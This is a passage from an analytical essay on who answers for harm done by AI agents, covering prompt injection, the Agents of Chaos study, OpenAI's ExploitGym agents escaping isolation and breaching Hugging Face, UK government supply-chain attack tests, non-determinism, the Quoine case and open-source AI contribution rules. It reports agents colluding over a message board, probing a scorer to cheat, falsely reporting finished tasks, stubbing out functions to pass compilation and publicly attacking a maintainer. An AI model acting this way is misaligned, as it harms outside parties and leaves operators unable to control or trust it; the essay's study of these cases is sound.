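In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a man emails a shop's AI agent about a refund and adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to send him the details of the last ten customers. A clerk who noticed the line would not obey it, but the agent receives the email and the shop's instructions as text in the same input. Training makes the model more likely to follow the shop's instructions and treat the email only as information, but nothing guarantees that it will. The text can also sit on a web page or in a shared document, in which case the attacker need not know who the operator is.

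If the attack works, the attacker is the one who intended the harm. On the operator-intent account, the attacker was using the agent for those few steps, much as a thief drives a stolen van. The difficulty is that the shop also left the agent open to misuse by giving it customer records and letting it read mail from anyone.

A stranger can often get an agent to do something its operator did not intend just by asking. *Agents of Chaos* tested this over two weeks in early 2026 with six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, lasting memory and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. The agents could also talk to people on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Anyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner, with no authority over it. Twenty AI researchers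 used the agents normally or tried to break them through impersonation, manipulation, prompt injection and other methods.

The paper describes eleven failures. Agents complied with non-owners, gave away sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as their owners. In one case, a conflict arose over keeping information confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely, without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone. The owner had given the agent email to handle messages and is unlikely to have intended it to protect a secret this way.

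Agents also reported finishing tasks when the state of the machine showed they had not. An owner who relies on such reports may think she is in control when she isn't. Degioanni argues that oversight has to draw on records the agent cannot alter, rather than on the agent's own account of what it did.

The study shows that an agent can do what somebody else wants even when its owner has full administrative control. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because it was exploratory. The researchers were trying to cause failures, and one clear example was enough to demonstrate a weakness. The agents also had broader permissions than a careful business would allow. Even so, some attempts failed because agents refused to help forge emails or rejected attempts to manipulate them.

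### Agents that direct other agents

Operators increasingly use agents in groups. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to start a small number of subagents and hand them parts of a task. The operator writes one instruction, and the main agent turns it into several for the subagents to follow. If the main agent leaves out a restriction, a subagent can follow its instructions exactly and still do something the operator ruled out.

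The other agents may also belong to someone else. An organisation's agents will meet those of its customers and suppliers, and those of outsiders it knows nothing about, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The Australian government commissioned a study of such interactions from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation.

The largest known incident involved agents that had the same operator and were not supposed to be in contact. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a security flaw in software and write code to exploit it. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to its technical report, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators say that some may be impossible.

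The agents were meant to work in isolation, without open access to the internet. They began leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board and got online. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

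OpenAI then let outsiders examine the evidence. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

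The messages changed what agents did. According to a conference talk by an OpenAI security engineer, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the agents used names such as "Jan18", and one asked another to hold off on an action until it received confirmation. OpenAI names three causes of the incident: impossible tasks, the agents' persistence, and messages that led other agents away from their goal. Obstacles and messages seem to have reinforced each other. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

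OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions online so that they could cheat. According to noze's summary, METR found that they were trying to understand how ExploitGym's scorer, the software that marks the answers, worked. These explanations overlap, since an agent trying to cheat might look for the answers or study how they are marked. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove what OpenAI says the agents were looking for, but it would do little about agents trying to learn how the scorer worked. Any interpretation of the agents' motives calls for some caution because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

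On either explanation, harming Hugging Face was not the aim. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So agents that were apparently trying to do well in a test carried out a serious break-in that their operator, OpenAI, did not want.

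However, OpenAI was closer to this harm than to the one in Australia. It had asked the ExploitGym agents to attack software and was relying on the test's isolation to contain the attacks, whereas it had never asked the Medicare agent to break into anything. It also had more warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

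OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The jury in *Stout* found the railway company careless even though the employee who saw boys on the turntable had told nobody in charge. The cases differ because a turntable latch is cheap and the agents exploited a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. But OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents in this test had taken over one of its systems.

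### What people still choose

People who want to keep operators answerable reply that an agent starts only with what somebody gives it. In Degioanni's version, people hand over the task, the tools and the credentials, then put guardrails around the result. On this view, if the agent goes wrong, someone chose the goal badly, granted too much access or set limits that were too weak.

There is decent evidence that these choices matter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the scaffold and standing instructions from its public products, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than a hundred. These were preliminary experiments by a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe, but a change that large is hard to dismiss. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, an OpenAI model attacked an outside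 website. It didn't need to escape its test environment, because what OpenAI calls a misconfiguration had given it internet access. An expert quoted by Scimex says an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change.

Operators can act on this without following every step an agent takes, which no person could do. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a human review and approve what they do. It published that advice on 11 August, a month before OpenAI's email about Medicare.

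The reply works best for instructions that don't specify how to do the task. If the shop doesn't say whom the agent may email and gives it an account that can reach anyone, the shop chose to leave that gap. It can close the gap by restricting the account to customers, without having to predict the email to the bank.

When an agent gets around an obstacle, the strength of the reply depends on what the agent used to do it. OpenAI gave the Medicare agent internet access and no one was watching it, so the reply is strong there. At Hugging Face, the agents got past limits that OpenAI had set. People chose those limits, but they did not choose for them to fail. The question is then whether they had enough warning to choose better ones, as OpenAI arguably did by 7 July.

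The reply applies less well to prompt injection and obedience to strangers. The operator decides who can reach the agent and what it can access, but the stranger supplies the goal, which was supposed to come from the operator. The reply shows that the shop may have been careless with its customers' data, but not that it intended the theft.

An operator has the least control when agents direct one another. She can decide whether her agent may start subagents and restrict what each one can do. But nobody at OpenAI chose to give the ExploitGym agents a message board. And when a shop's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's, the shop can limit its own agent but can't control what the supplier's agent writes to it.

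## Does non-determinism reduce the operator's accountability?

The shop's refund agent is non-deterministic, meaning that it can give different outputs for the same input, so it might have handled the lamp complaint differently on another run. An operator whose agent has done harm may therefore blame bad luck, saying that the agent behaves properly nearly every time and that nobody could have known this run would be different. Whether that is a good excuse depends on exactly what she could not know, which depends on where the variation comes from.

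### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score. Then comes sampling, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes as turning the model's output into a probability distribution and picking a token from it by chance. The usual formula, called softmax, is:

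pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is a setting called temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the refund agent is about to write the first word of its next step, and only three words are possible.

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| ask | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
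| report | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent starts with "report" about once in eleven runs. Lowering the temperature makes that rarer. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the highest-scoring word, which here is always "refund".

That should remove the variation, but Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, notes that commercial services still give different answers at temperature zero. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. On a calculator that keeps four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. If two words have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model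 picks.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the varying order to batching. A server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers. In the passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is that the load on the server keeps changing, and the batch size with it. The refund agent's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Many engineers assume instead that the order varies because a GPU does thousands of operations at once and some happen to finish first. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), an engineer's post about incidents that nobody can re-run, calls this explanation intuitive and mostly false. Multiplying the same matrices twice on one chip gives results that match to the last bit.

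Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that changing the batch size, GPU count or GPU version can alter a model's responses significantly. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain. In an agent, the effects extend further, because a different word can lead to a different tool call.

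The same request can also turn out differently because the company that provides the model has updated it without telling the shop, or because circumstances have changed. For example, a web page may have new text, or the customer may have had another refund since last week. Neither is strictly non-determinism, because the system or its input is no longer the same, but the shop's staff would have trouble telling the difference.

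### Random, unpredictable, irreproducible

People often use "non-deterministic" for three separate complaints: that the output is random, that the operator could not predict it, and that nobody can reproduce it afterwards. A system can have any of these properties without the others. A die roll is random, but its odds are known. A program that computes the digits of pi is deterministic, but hardly anyone could name the millionth digit before running it. A simulation that draws random numbers will repeat exactly if someone has saved the number it started from. Nobody can reproduce a car crash, even if chance played no part in it.

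Because of randomness, the operator cannot choose what the agent does on a given run. But suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at somebody and pulls the trigger. Nobody would excuse him on the grounds that he could not control which chamber came up, because he chose to pull the trigger and he chose the odds. An operator similarly chooses whether to run the agent and what it can access, and often chooses the temperature setting too.

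Security testers already had tools with an element of chance, such as fuzzers, which send large numbers of odd inputs to a program to see what breaks. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that what a fuzzer discovers is indeterminate, but its output is only an inert list of findings. The tester can accept not knowing what it will find because the findings do nothing until somebody acts on them. An agent with an email account is different because the account lets it act on its own output.

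Unpredictability affects what an operator can foresee. Matthias argued that operators of learning machines lose control because they cannot predict what the machines will do. His argument applies equally to a learning machine that always gives the same output for the same input. If the operator-intent account fails for AI agents on his grounds, it would still fail if the batch problem were fixed.

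Irreproducibility matters only after the harm has happened, so it can't have affected what the operator foresaw or controlled. It makes it harder to explain and prove what happened. Suppose the shop's manager gives the agent the lamp complaint fifty more times and gets fifty ordinary refunds. That doesn't show that the email to the bank was a one-off, or that the fault has gone. An agent that accuses one customer in a thousand would still produce fifty clean runs in a row about 95% of the time. The manager would learn far more from logs made during the original run. Without them, she may be unable to account for what happened, even if she did nothing wrong beforehand.

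### Foreseeing a rate

Suppose an agent does a certain kind of harm with probability p each time it runs. The chance that a single run goes well is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harm is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 1,000, a single run has a 99.9% chance of causing no harm. The chance of at least one harm rises to about 10% over 100 runs, 63% over 1,000 runs and 95% over 3,000 runs. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a week at this rate should expect about one false accusation a week. The shop can't call an accusation unforeseeable just because it didn't know which customer would be accused. Similarly, the railway company in *Stout* could be liable without having expected Henry in particular.

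The same defect can surprise one party and be almost certain to affect another. A woman who uses the agent once, to chase her own refund, runs a risk of one in 1,000 and could honestly be surprised if it went wrong. The developer's model may run a million times a month across all its customers, so the developer should expect about a thousand such incidents a month. The shop should expect a number between these two. It also has its own records to learn from and can spread the cost of a check over many refunds.

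Foreseeing a rate of harm does not make someone blameworthy. Any large delivery company knows that its vans will hit something this year, and people don't think it should stop delivering. Blame depends on whether the benefit justifies the risk and whether the company took sensible precautions. A court would probably ask the same questions in a negligence claim against an AI company, and the company can't avoid them by saying that its agent is random.

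It is often unsafe to assume that agent runs fail independently. Thousands of runs may use the same model and read the same poisoned web page, and then they will fail together. The average number of harms, n times p, stays the same, but many harms will occur at once after long periods with none. An operator who has seen only one of those harmless periods will underestimate p.

The operator also has to estimate p. If the true rate were one in 1,000, then 3,000 test runs would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. An operator who sees none in 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, but after only thirty clean runs she would still know little about failures that rare. Most operators have run far fewer than 3,000 tests, and Staufer and colleagues found that developers publish few results that operators could use instead.

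### Whose rate is it?

On 28 September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to prevent misuse, and the attacks harmed no real systems.

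At those rates, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs would be 97% with Astra and 48% with Sol. Anyone who read the report and then ran Astra on similar work with the filters off could not reasonably be surprised by an attack.

Very few operators work under those conditions, though, and other tests gave different results. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports the opposite ranking, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from a software security company, describes one simulation behind that claim. Astra drew 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or roughly one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a deployment script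 to bypass a safeguard. Astra was still flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

These results don't contradict each other, because they count different events in different settings. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol broke the rules in 12.6% of runs in another set of UK AISI tests, where models had to find hidden strings in simulated networks. The other four models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. Depending on the test, Sol's rate of misbehaviour is 12.6%, 6.3%, or something closer to one in 740 if it did as many of the simulated tasks as Astra. Sol has no single rate, because the rate also depends on its scaffold, its permissions and the job it has to do. The shop might reasonably prefer the figure from the simulation with Slack messages and databases, since that setting is more like its own business,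 but that simulation didn't include handling refunds.

Averages over several models can also mislead. In one UK AISI exercise, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Of the 19 such actions UK AISI counted, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The 8% rate therefore probably overstates the risk for operators of other models and understates it for operators of Mythos 5.

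The people running a test can also change the rate. The instructions for that exercise named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. But according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. UK AISI thinks this may have contributed to what happened. An operator who leaves out an instruction like that makes a bad outcome more likely, whether or not she realises it.

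### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore courts have considered a case in which an automated system's behaviour surprised everyone involved, and they relied heavily on the system being deterministic.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2 traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost single-handedly. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

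On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its pricing program. The program stopped receiving outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody got a warning, because the alert was switched off. The existing orders ran out over the next six days. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and bought ether on their behalf at the best price on offer, which by then was Boonen's fallback. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, around 250 times the market price. One of them, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

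Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party only ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside. But everyone at B2C2 learned of the trades afterwards, so the court had to decide whose knowledge, if anyone's, counted.

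In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender. The relevant knowledge for a blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and turns it on, whereas the person who switches on trading software has little to do with how it behaves. Thorley reasoned that a court should therefore consider what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He accepted that the programmer, Boonen, had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew that the orders might run out, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever trade at that price and hadn't set out to exploit anyone's mistake. Quoine's defence therefore failed, although Thorley called this the most troubling part of the case.

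In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with him on this point. They also thought the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Even assuming the mistake was about the terms, they asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Commentators had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that programmers needn't foresee the particular mistake, because the legal test covers a type of mistake and not its details. They also extended the relevant period up to the moment of the contract, so if the person running the program learns of the problem by then and lets it carry on in order to profit, the programmer's earlier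 innocence won't help.

The case is about contracts, so it can't settle who should pay when an agent injures a stranger. Still, both steps in its reasoning fit an operator who knows how often her agent fails. She doesn't have to foresee the particular accident to be accountable for it, and what she learns after she switches the agent on counts against her.

### What determinism did for the judges

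The majority defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input. They also said that B2C2's software couldn't develop its own responses to changing conditions, which is a different property, but they treated the two as the same. This let them trace the price of 10 bitcoin back to Boonen, who could explain to the court why he had entered it. The trades were still not predictable, since the majority said that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" of events.

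B2C2's software met both halves of the definition, but a language model can meet the first without the second. Someone could run a model at temperature zero, on fixed hardware with a fixed batch size, and get the same answer every time. That would satisfy the first half, but if the model quoted an absurd price, no programmer could explain the choice because no programmer had made it. Conversely, if Boonen had entered two fallback prices and had his software pick one at random, the software would fail the first half, but the judges could still have questioned him about both prices. They needed a human reason behind the output. In 2017 they could find one behind a deterministic program, but a program can be deterministic without anyone having had a reason for a particular output.

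The majority tied their rule to deterministic algorithms and offered no rule for other kinds. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* applies that phrase to any algorithm that may give different outputs for the same input. That seems too broad, because the imaginary coin would then be enough to give Boonen's software a mind of its own.

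Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have avoided the problem by asking what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The answer was obvious, because Boonen had stated it in the subject line of an email. B2C2 could give the bitcoin back without losing anything it had bargained for, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority thought this approach artificial because the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm, without keeping any right to a last look at the price.

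Mance's test would work for a language model without changes, since it doesn't depend on how the program reached its price or what its programmer had in mind. If the shop's agent bought a lamp for 250 times its value, a court could ask whether the seller would have seen at once that something had gone wrong. The test works less well for harm that can't be undone, because agreeing afterwards that it was a mistake does little for someone like the customer whose bank froze her account.

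### When nobody can tell what the operator wanted

Happe and colleagues, who write about agents that break into systems to test their security, think non-determinism causes a deeper problem. A model may act and then make up a justification, and its written reasoning can't reliably be linked to what it did. In their view, this obscures the intent behind a particular attack and makes accountability for an autonomous failure "nearly impossible".

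Non-determinism may obscure why a model picked one attack over another, but there is usually separate evidence of what the operator wanted in their instructions, list of targets and the permissions they granted. The agent's behaviour is weaker evidence of the operator's intent than the behaviour of older tools was. If an old-fashioned scanner attacked a hospital, the most likely explanation was that somebody had entered the hospital's address. If an agent does it, the operator may have wanted the attack, or the agent may have strayed from a different task. Operators can therefore claim that they didn't intend the attack, which may be true and is hard to disprove when it is false.

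Happe and colleagues still hold that whoever delegates authority to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, by analogy with people who act through others. They argue that the operator can never pass all of that responsibility to the tool's maker or the model's provider. They make an exception where the model has a backdoor or the tool contains hidden malicious instructions. This position is hard to reconcile with "nearly impossible", unless the phrase refers to explaining an attack rather than being accountable for it.

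They are more forgiving towards the maker of a tool. In their thought experiment, the maker builds in the best safeguards available. Later the user swaps in a new model, or the provider upgrades the old one, and the more capable model gets past safeguards that had been good enough. If nobody could have anticipated this, blaming the maker would mean holding her retroactively accountable for something she could neither have known nor prevented at the time.

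The operator's accountability depends on who changed the model. If she swapped it herself, she chose to run a combination she hadn't tested. If the provider upgraded it without telling her, her test results describe a system she no longer uses, and she may have no way of knowing. This is about the best excuse she can draw from variation, but it weakens with time, because an operator who knows that providers update their models can repeat her tests or ask for a version that stays fixed.

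An operator also has difficulty pleading both bad luck and innocent intent, because evidence for one can weaken the other. Suppose a company's agent attacks an outside software project, as it does in 29.2% of runs. That rate makes it easy to believe that the company never asked for the attack, but if the figure was public, the company can hardly claim that nobody could have expected it. If the rate were one in a million, the company's surprise would be much more convincing, but investigators would have more reason to wonder whether somebody had asked for the attack.

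## Who answers for code that an agent writes?

In *Quoine*, Maxime Boonen could explain his trading software's fallback price to the court because he had chosen it himself. If an AI agent had written the software and picked the price, nobody could have explained to the court why it chose that price.

When an agent writes code, it makes a tool that people may keep using long after the agent has stopped. When the shop's refund agent emails a bank, it acts once, from the shop's account. But if the shop has an agent write a script to sort refund requests, the script may run every day for years without any model in it. If the shop shares the script, strangers may run it on computers the shop knows nothing about. It's also possible that nobody has ever read the script.

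People can check an agent's code before they rely on it, which is harder to do with its live actions. The refund agent's next email doesn't exist until the agent writes it, but a script is fixed text that someone can read and test on old refund requests. An operator who had time to do this has a weaker excuse if the script then does something she didn't foresee.

She loses that advantage if the agent publishes the code itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious package written by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python code. Switching off Mythos 5 would not have stopped the package,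 because an installed copy runs without the model that wrote it. Anthropic was both developer and operator, so there is little doubt that it has to answer for the package. But once strangers had installed it, Anthropic could do little except get it taken down and warn them.

### Who knew what

More people are usually involved. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up an open-source library that rounds prices, then submits the agent's change to the project. A volunteer reviews and approves the change, and the project releases a new version that includes it. The change contains a rounding error, so when the shop installs the update, it overcharges 4,000 customers.

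The programmer knew what the change was for and could have read it before sending it. She had no control over who used the library and may not have known that any shop did.

The reviewer saw the change and could have rejected it. He probably didn't see the prompt or the agent's failed attempts, and he may have had thirty other changes waiting for review.

The project set the rules for reviewers and decided when to release, and only it could withdraw the faulty version for everyone. But it gave the library away for free, probably under a licence that disclaims any warranty.

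The model's developer knew, or could have found out, roughly how often its model makes such mistakes, but it knew nothing about this particular change. Its contract may also make the customer responsible for errors.

On the operator-intent account, only the programmer set the agent to work, and she intended a faster library. Her intent clears her of trying to overcharge anyone, but it doesn't help decide which of these people should have caught the error. Open-source projects have made their own rules about this, and they mostly put the duty on whoever submits the code.

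### What open-source projects require

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the policies of six open-source projects and foundations as they stood in early May 2026.

| Organisation | What it asks of a person who uses AI | Contributor with no human behind it |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM (compiler tools) | Read all of the code first, label it, and answer questions about it | Ban |
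| matplotlib (charts) | Understand the change and explain why it is right | Ban, with possible report to GitHub |
| SymPy (algebra) | Understand and defend the code | No provision |
| OpenInfra Foundation | Understand the code and label it | No provision |
| Apache Software Foundation | Check the licensing; a label is optional | No provision |
| Linux Foundation | Check the licensing and the AI tool's terms | No provision |

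LLVM's policy makes the contributor the author of everything she submits, and "fully accountable" for it. She must also answer questions about it, and Manita and Amari take this to mean answering without going back to the AI. The requirement is clever because a reviewer who can't see whether she read the code can still check it by asking her why the code has a particular loop.

The four policies with no provision make "the contributor" responsible, which achieves little if the contributor is an agent. In that case, as someone wrote on SymPy's mailing list, "no human will be held accountable". In February, Manita proposed an amendment to close this gap, so he isn't a neutral observer. SymPy closed his proposal in March without adopting it. LLVM and matplotlib refuse code contributed by an agent, so they don't have to find out who runs the agent, but they still have to recognise that it is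 one.

*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that every change needs. A contributor uses that line to certify where the code came from and that she may submit it, and only a human can legally do this. She must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. In a procedure for finding bugs, the page adds that an AI assistant must never send anything itself. An agent acting without a human therefore has no proper way to contribute, although the page doesn't discuss that case directly.

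An earlier version of the Linux kernel page also told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag if they used AI. At a meeting on 8 October 2026, maintainers agreed to drop it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks it matters whether people understand their code, not which tools they used. He sarcastically suggested that a developer who wanted rules about AI should give up compilers too, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* also reports. The comparison is limited because a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas an agent can produce text that no person has written or read.

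A human signs the code with or without the tag, so dropping the tag doesn't change who answers for it. But reviewers then have one less clue about whether the signer has read the code.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

On 9 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent matplotlib a small change meant to make it run slightly faster. Willison (2026) notes that the change responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label that projects use for jobs suited to newcomers. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, the scaffold used in *Agents of Chaos*. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request under matplotlib's ban on agents. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name, accusing him of gatekeeping, prejudice and insecurity. That week the account also sent a change to SymPy. People there recognised the account and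 turned it away, although SymPy's policy didn't cover agents.

The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human intervention. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several models. He said he had neither asked for the post nor read it before it went out, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

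Nobody seems to have independently confirmed that an agent wrote the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls the author an "alleged" agent and notes that humans were plainly behind a lot of the supposed agent behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An operator who wrote the post himself would have good reason to say his agent did.

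Even if the operator's account is true, it is a poor excuse. His experiment was meant to show what the agent would do without anyone checking, so not having read the post is little defense. He did intend the agent to submit changes to matplotlib, which already barred agents from doing so, though he may not have known that. He could hardly have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular, but project maintainers reject changes every day, and he had given the agent the means to publish whatever it wrote next.

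His anonymity matters more to accountability than his intentions do. He chose to explain himself and apologise, but nobody could have made him do either. Weinstock calls this sort of agent a fox, and it was still one after its owner came forward anonymously.

The contribution rules were also of limited use to Shambaugh. matplotlib's ban kept the code out, as intended, but the harm came from a blog post. Manita and Amari found nothing about attacks of this kind in any of the six policies, or in the AI regulations and standards they compared with the policies.

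### A million lines in eleven days

The rule that the submitter answers for her code works best if she can know what is in it. That becomes difficult when agents produce code faster than anyone can read it.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. Mistakes in handling memory kept making it crash, and another language, Rust, catches many of these automatically. In May 2026, he used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate the whole program into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines without comments. The translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising, and the merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the translation looking successful, but he also lists its mistakes.

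Suppose a reviewer can read 500 lines an hour with care. That speed is only an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it:

1,009,272 lines ÷ 500 lines an hour ≈ 2,019 hours ≈ 252 eight-hour days

That is about a year's work, even without comparing the translation with the original. If the translation had been no longer than the original, the review would still have taken 134 days. A reviewer who read ten times as fast would need 25 working days for the actual translation. To finish in the 11 days, he would have to read more than one line a second, day and night.

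Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing it with the original, but his confidence came mostly from other checks. Bun already had a large set of automated tests, written in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He didn't delete or skip any tests, and he made sure that they were running. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that the change was wrong. When Sumner found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, for instance, he wanted the program to compile, and Claude was working towards that by replacing faulty functions with empty ones.

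After the merge, the Bun team added automated security reviews and round-the-clock fuzzing. By July they knew of 19 things the translation had broken, and had fixed them all.

Two of the 19 show that reading and testing can miss different mistakes. In Zig, an instruction inside an "assert" always runs. The Rust command that looks equivalent is removed from the released version of a program, and in one place a necessary step was removed with it. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference because they look almost the same. In another place, Claude had set a size to 64 where the original had 2,048, next to a comment calling the number a stand-in. This lowered a limit on filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the new limit. The tests had not caught this, but anyone who read the comment would probably have asked about it.

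A translation is also about the easiest case to test, because the old program defines the correct behavior. With a new feature, somebody has to define it, and the tests can be wrong too.

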